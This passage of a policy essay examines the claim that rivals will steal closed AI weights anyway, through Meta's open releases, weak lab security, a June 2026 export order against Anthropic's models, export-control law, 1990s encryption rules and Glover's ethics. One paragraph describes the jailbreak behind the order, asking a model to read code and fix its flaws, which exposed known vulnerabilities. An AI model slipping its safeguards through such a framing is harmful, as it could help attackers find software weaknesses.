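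The defence works badly for methods. Lennart Heim considers weights easier to protect than research ideas. If he is right, Meta had a better chance of protecting the weights it published than the methods it keeps secret. Meta can give a better reason for hiding its methods: it wants to keep them from OpenAI and Google, which are unlikely to send spies. But that means secrecy is useful against everyone who won't or can't steal, even if one determined state steals the secret. Critics of the 2024 letter make the same argument for keeping weights from criminals.

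Since 2024, China's open models have become much better, so Zuckerberg can now argue that rivals will soon build something similar, and he no longer needs to assume they will steal it. Models have also become more dangerous, which gives Meta a good reason to test each one before publishing it. Meta says Muse Spark Open met the release thresholds in the company's safety framework, and Zuckerberg has given Meta's independent directors the power to approve such criteria.

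This caution is reasonable, but it gives up an important part of the original argument. If China will get a dangerous model whether or not Meta publishes it, Meta's tests can only protect people from everyone else who would download it. The paragraph on China in the 2024 letter left out these other users, but Meta's present policy takes them into account.

### Developers who fear theft and build anyway

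Dario Amodei fears that the most powerful AI could give an authoritarian state permanent military superiority. Yet by informed estimates, security at leading American companies is at least two RAND levels below what it would take to stop such a state's best effort. Anthropic has also dropped its promise to pause development if its protections fell behind. This is far too little protection if stolen weights could do what Amodei fears.

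He could answer that he has never called theft certain. A company that fears theft but can't afford strong security isn't inconsistent when it buys what it can. But these companies could afford more security, and choose to spend much of their money and effort on building the next model instead. That choice is consistent with their warnings only if slowing down would be more dangerous than the added risk of theft.

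Anthropic's executives do believe this, and like Zuckerberg, they argue that their own restraint would achieve little because others would bring about the same result. They say competitors would carry on if Anthropic stopped alone, while he said spies would take the weights if they were kept closed. Anthropic's claim is easier to check, because anyone can see its competitors releasing new models, whereas nobody outside an intelligence service can count the thefts. The weakness of the argument is that competitors can say the same about Anthropic.

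Strong warnings can also have consequences for the company that makes them. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) argues that Amodei's writing on national security, including a June 2026 post, made even excessive government concern look reasonable. Later that month the government acted against Anthropic's models.

### The order of June 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent it a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban applied inside and outside the United States, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane, the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so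 it switched off both models for everyone.

The reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company says this turned up a few minor, already known flaws. An unnamed senior official gave a less flattering account in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), blaming the company's response when the government raised its concerns.

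The order was of little use against theft. Anyone who had copied Fable 5's weights on 11 June could have kept running them throughout the suspension. The ban on foreign employees might have stopped a spy among them, but it would not have stopped a spy with American citizenship. Lawful users lost access to the model, which Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. An advocate of open release could cite the order as a strong example of a restriction that falls on the wrong people.

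Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies one of the two legal grounds as section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on exporting civilian technology that also has military uses. Section 744.22 is meant to keep American technology from foreign military intelligence services. This makes the mismatch more striking, because those services are among the few organisations that might be able to steal the weights, and so are the least likely to need an account with Anthropic.

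Still, officials can consistently restrict access without stopping theft. A criminal abroad who can't break into Anthropic might well use a jailbreak, and shutting down the service stops that person. The US government has also acted against theft by prosecuting Linwei Ding for stealing Google's secrets and publishing warnings about distillation. The fairer complaint is that the order was disproportionate, because the government took a model away from everybody over a narrow jailbreak while letting companies decide how securely to guard the weights of equally capable models.

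The Commerce Department eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June and withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* criticises the government for acting without published criteria against a company it was already fighting in court.

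Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, reports that many more businesses were talking about open models after the suspension, and that the most capable of these models were Chinese. The order was meant to protect American technology from foreigners, but it therefore also gave American companies a reason to build on Chinese technology.

Anthropic used a form of the "they will have it anyway" argument in its reply to the order, saying that the ability in question was "widely available from other models", including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Unlike the theft premise, this claim was about the present and one narrow ability, and officials could have checked it quickly. American export law treats claims about what is already on the market very differently from guesses about what someone may steal.

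### The foreign availability test

The law has long recognised that a country gains little by refusing to sell what its rivals can buy elsewhere. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to have a process for assessing whether this is so. The detailed rules are in part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations and apply to items controlled for national security. Foreign availability exists when three conditions hold:

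1. The other country can obtain the item in fact from a source outside the United States.
2. The item is comparable in quality to the American one, judged by such things as its function, performance and service life.
3. There is enough of it to make the American control ineffective. For a hostile country, this means enough to meet its military needs, so that American exports would add nothing significant.

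| Condition | A Chinese model with published weights | An American model that China might steal |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact from abroad | Yes, anyone can download it | No, a theft that may happen supplies nothing yet |
| Comparable quality | Depends on the tests and on which abilities matter | Yes, if the theft succeeds, until the developer has a better model |
| Sufficient quantity | Yes, for anyone with the chips to run it | Yes, if the theft succeeds and the thief has enough chips |

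The possibility of theft does not meet the first condition. A completed theft is a harder case, because the rival state then has the model in fact. But the 2018 act uses the phrase "a foreign item", which is an odd description of an American weight file copied to a computer in Beijing. The applicant would also have to prove the theft, and a spy agency does not produce the kinds of evidence suggested in the regulation, such as advertisements and sales receipts.

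Counting possible theft as availability abroad would let a company escape export controls by guarding its technology badly, and the controls would be weakest for the companies that most needed to improve their security. Even when an item is available abroad, the President can keep it under control for up to 18 months while the government negotiates with the foreign suppliers to cut off the supply. Applied to weights, the same approach of first trying to stop a leak points to better security before publication.

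Anthropic's argument about GPT-5.5 would also fail the formal test, because GPT-5.5 is American. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that Z.ai published the next day, is a better comparison. According to Kahn, a security company found that GLM-5.2 could spot many of the same flaws that Mythos could, but saw no sign that it could combine them into working attacks by itself. GLM-5.2 was probably good enough at finding simple flaws to make a ban on Fable 5 futile for that purpose, but not for building attacks.

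The second legal ground for the June order, section 4817 of the 2018 act, contains a weaker version of the same idea. It describes a process in which several agencies decide which "emerging and foundational technologies" to control. They must consider how far other countries have developed a technology and how effectively controls would limit its spread. Kessler's answer to Congress suggests that nobody outside the Commerce Department weighed these questions before the letter went out. Whether the law required such a review for an interim order of this kind is a question for lawyers, but a review would have been the obvious occasion to ask whether foreigners could get the same help elsewhere.

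### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has abandoned one major export control largely because the technology was already abroad. Until 1996, it treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a State Department licence to export it. Companies could fairly easily export products with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. By 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation had built a machine for less than $250,000 that could try them all in about 12 seconds. The machine found a 56-bit key, which has 65,536 times as many possible values, in 56 hours.

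Foreign customers who bought American products therefore got weak encryption, but they could buy stronger products elsewhere. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Software companies complained that they were losing sales for nothing, and many members of Congress supported a bill to relax the controls. A federal appeals court ruled that source code was a form of speech, though it later agreed to rehear the case.

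In January 2000 the US government gave way and let companies export retail encryption products of any strength after a single technical review, except to a few countries it accused of sponsoring terrorism. People could also post encryption source code online if they notified the government. Under the new rule, posting the code did not count as a knowing export to a banned country, even though anyone in the world might download it.

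The relaxation of encryption controls is a weaker precedent for open release than it appears, because it did not come about through the foreign availability test. When President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department in 1996, his executive order exempted encryption from the test. He had determined that exporting these products could harm national security even where comparable ones were available abroad, and that discussing their availability in court could reveal classified information. Officials could still consider foreign products, but nobody could force them to lift a control on that basis. The government relaxed its policy in 2000 because of commercial and political pressure, and foreign products were a large part of the argument.

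The encryption precedent also rested on foreign products that were already for sale. Nobody needed to predict that Russia would steal an American encryption program, since a Russian company could buy a Finnish or Israeli one. In this respect, encryption resembles a model that is no better than GLM-5.3, and so already has a foreign substitute, rather than a closed model that is six months ahead.

Encryption also differs from AI in what a wrongdoer can do with it. Exporting strong encryption made American eavesdropping harder, but it mostly helped people protect themselves. A criminal who encrypts his messages is harder for the police to investigate, but encrypting them doesn't help him harm others by, for example, breaking into a hospital's computers, as a model that can build attacks could.

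The episode does support Zuckerberg's point that weakening products harms lawful users. Many websites left the old export-grade encryption from the 1990s switched on after the rules changed. In 2015, 15 years after the government had given up the restriction, researchers found that attackers could trick browsers and servers into using this encryption and then read the traffic. The restriction had been aimed at foreigners, but it was still putting ordinary users at risk, including Americans.

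### The 2025 rule on closed weights

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published the first American export control specifically for model weights, as part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule mainly about chips. A developer would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, with exceptions for companies from 18 close allies. According to Mowshowitz, training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10^25 calculations, so the limit was about 2.6 times as high.

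Published weights were exempt from export controls, no matter how much computing was used to train them. Under section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, technology counts as published if anyone may obtain it and pass it on, and the regulations generally don't control published technology. The Commerce Department also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, partly because the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones.

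As a result, a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to a single bank in Brazil, but not to put the same file on the internet, where the bank and the Chinese army could both download it. This is defensible as a policy on publishing, which American law treats with special care, but it makes little sense as a way of keeping weights from China. It would also have given a company with a blocked sale a reason to publish the model instead.

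The rule did allow for the possibility that controls would be futile. It exempted any closed model trained with less computing than the largest open one, so the limit would have risen as open models grew. This was a kind of automatic availability test, based on what people could already download. But training computation is a poor measure of quality, because developers keep finding ways to get better models out of less computing. A large but mediocre open model could therefore have exempted a much better closed model trained with less computing.

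Here too, the government treated possible theft as a reason for stricter security rather than for exemption, and it set security standards for places abroad that would hold controlled weights. The export rule had much less influence over how well developers guarded the same weights at home, where the most capable models are and where a spy would probably look first.

The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It said the rule would stifle American innovation, burden companies with new requirements and offend dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. It did not argue that China would steal the weights anyway. Thirteen months later, when the same administration wanted to restrict Fable 5, it had no general rule on weights to apply and wrote a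 letter to one company.

### What inconsistency is evidence of

Advocates' failure to apply the premise consistently doesn't refute the claim that rival states will steal closed weights. Whether Chinese intelligence has a copy of Muse Wonder doesn't depend on what Meta does with its other models or what Zuckerberg left out of an essay.

Inconsistency is some evidence of what people believe. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there was a 50 per cent chance that Zuckerberg sincerely held the theft premise in 2024. Suppose also that someone who held it would leave it out of an essay like his 2026 one half the time, since Washington was then furious about Chinese copying, and that someone who did not hold it would leave it out 95 per cent of the time. The omission then lowers the chance that he held it from 50 per cent to about 34. This modest change concerns only his beliefs. He never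 offered inside knowledge of Chinese spying, so his doubts would hardly change anyone's estimate of how often it succeeds.

The excuse that someone else will do it anyway is much older than AI. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical or biological weapons because another scientist would otherwise take it. Glover judges actions largely by their consequences, so he takes the excuse seriously. If the result would be the same, an objection to taking the job has to rest on something else, such as the example it sets for other scientists.

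Publishing weights has the same result as having them stolen only if the thief would have got the model just as soon and made just as much use of it, and if nobody else would gain anything from its publication. The first condition could be true of a few spy agencies. The second is almost never true, because the purpose of publishing a model is to make it available to everyone else.

Glover also discusses people who do make a difference but say it is too small to matter. He imagines a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of 100 beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one bean from every bowl. The whole village goes hungry, but each bandit can say he has harmed nobody, because no villager could notice the loss of a single bean. Glover holds that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

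An AI company can excuse weak security on the grounds that its own efforts would make little difference. Suppose that four companies have equally good models and that China has a 50 per cent chance of stealing each one within six months, independently of the others. China then has a 94 per cent chance of stealing at least one. If a single company spends heavily and cuts its own risk to 10 per cent, the overall risk falls only to 89 per cent, and its managers may well conclude that the money was wasted. If all four companies do the same, the overall risk falls to 34 per cent.
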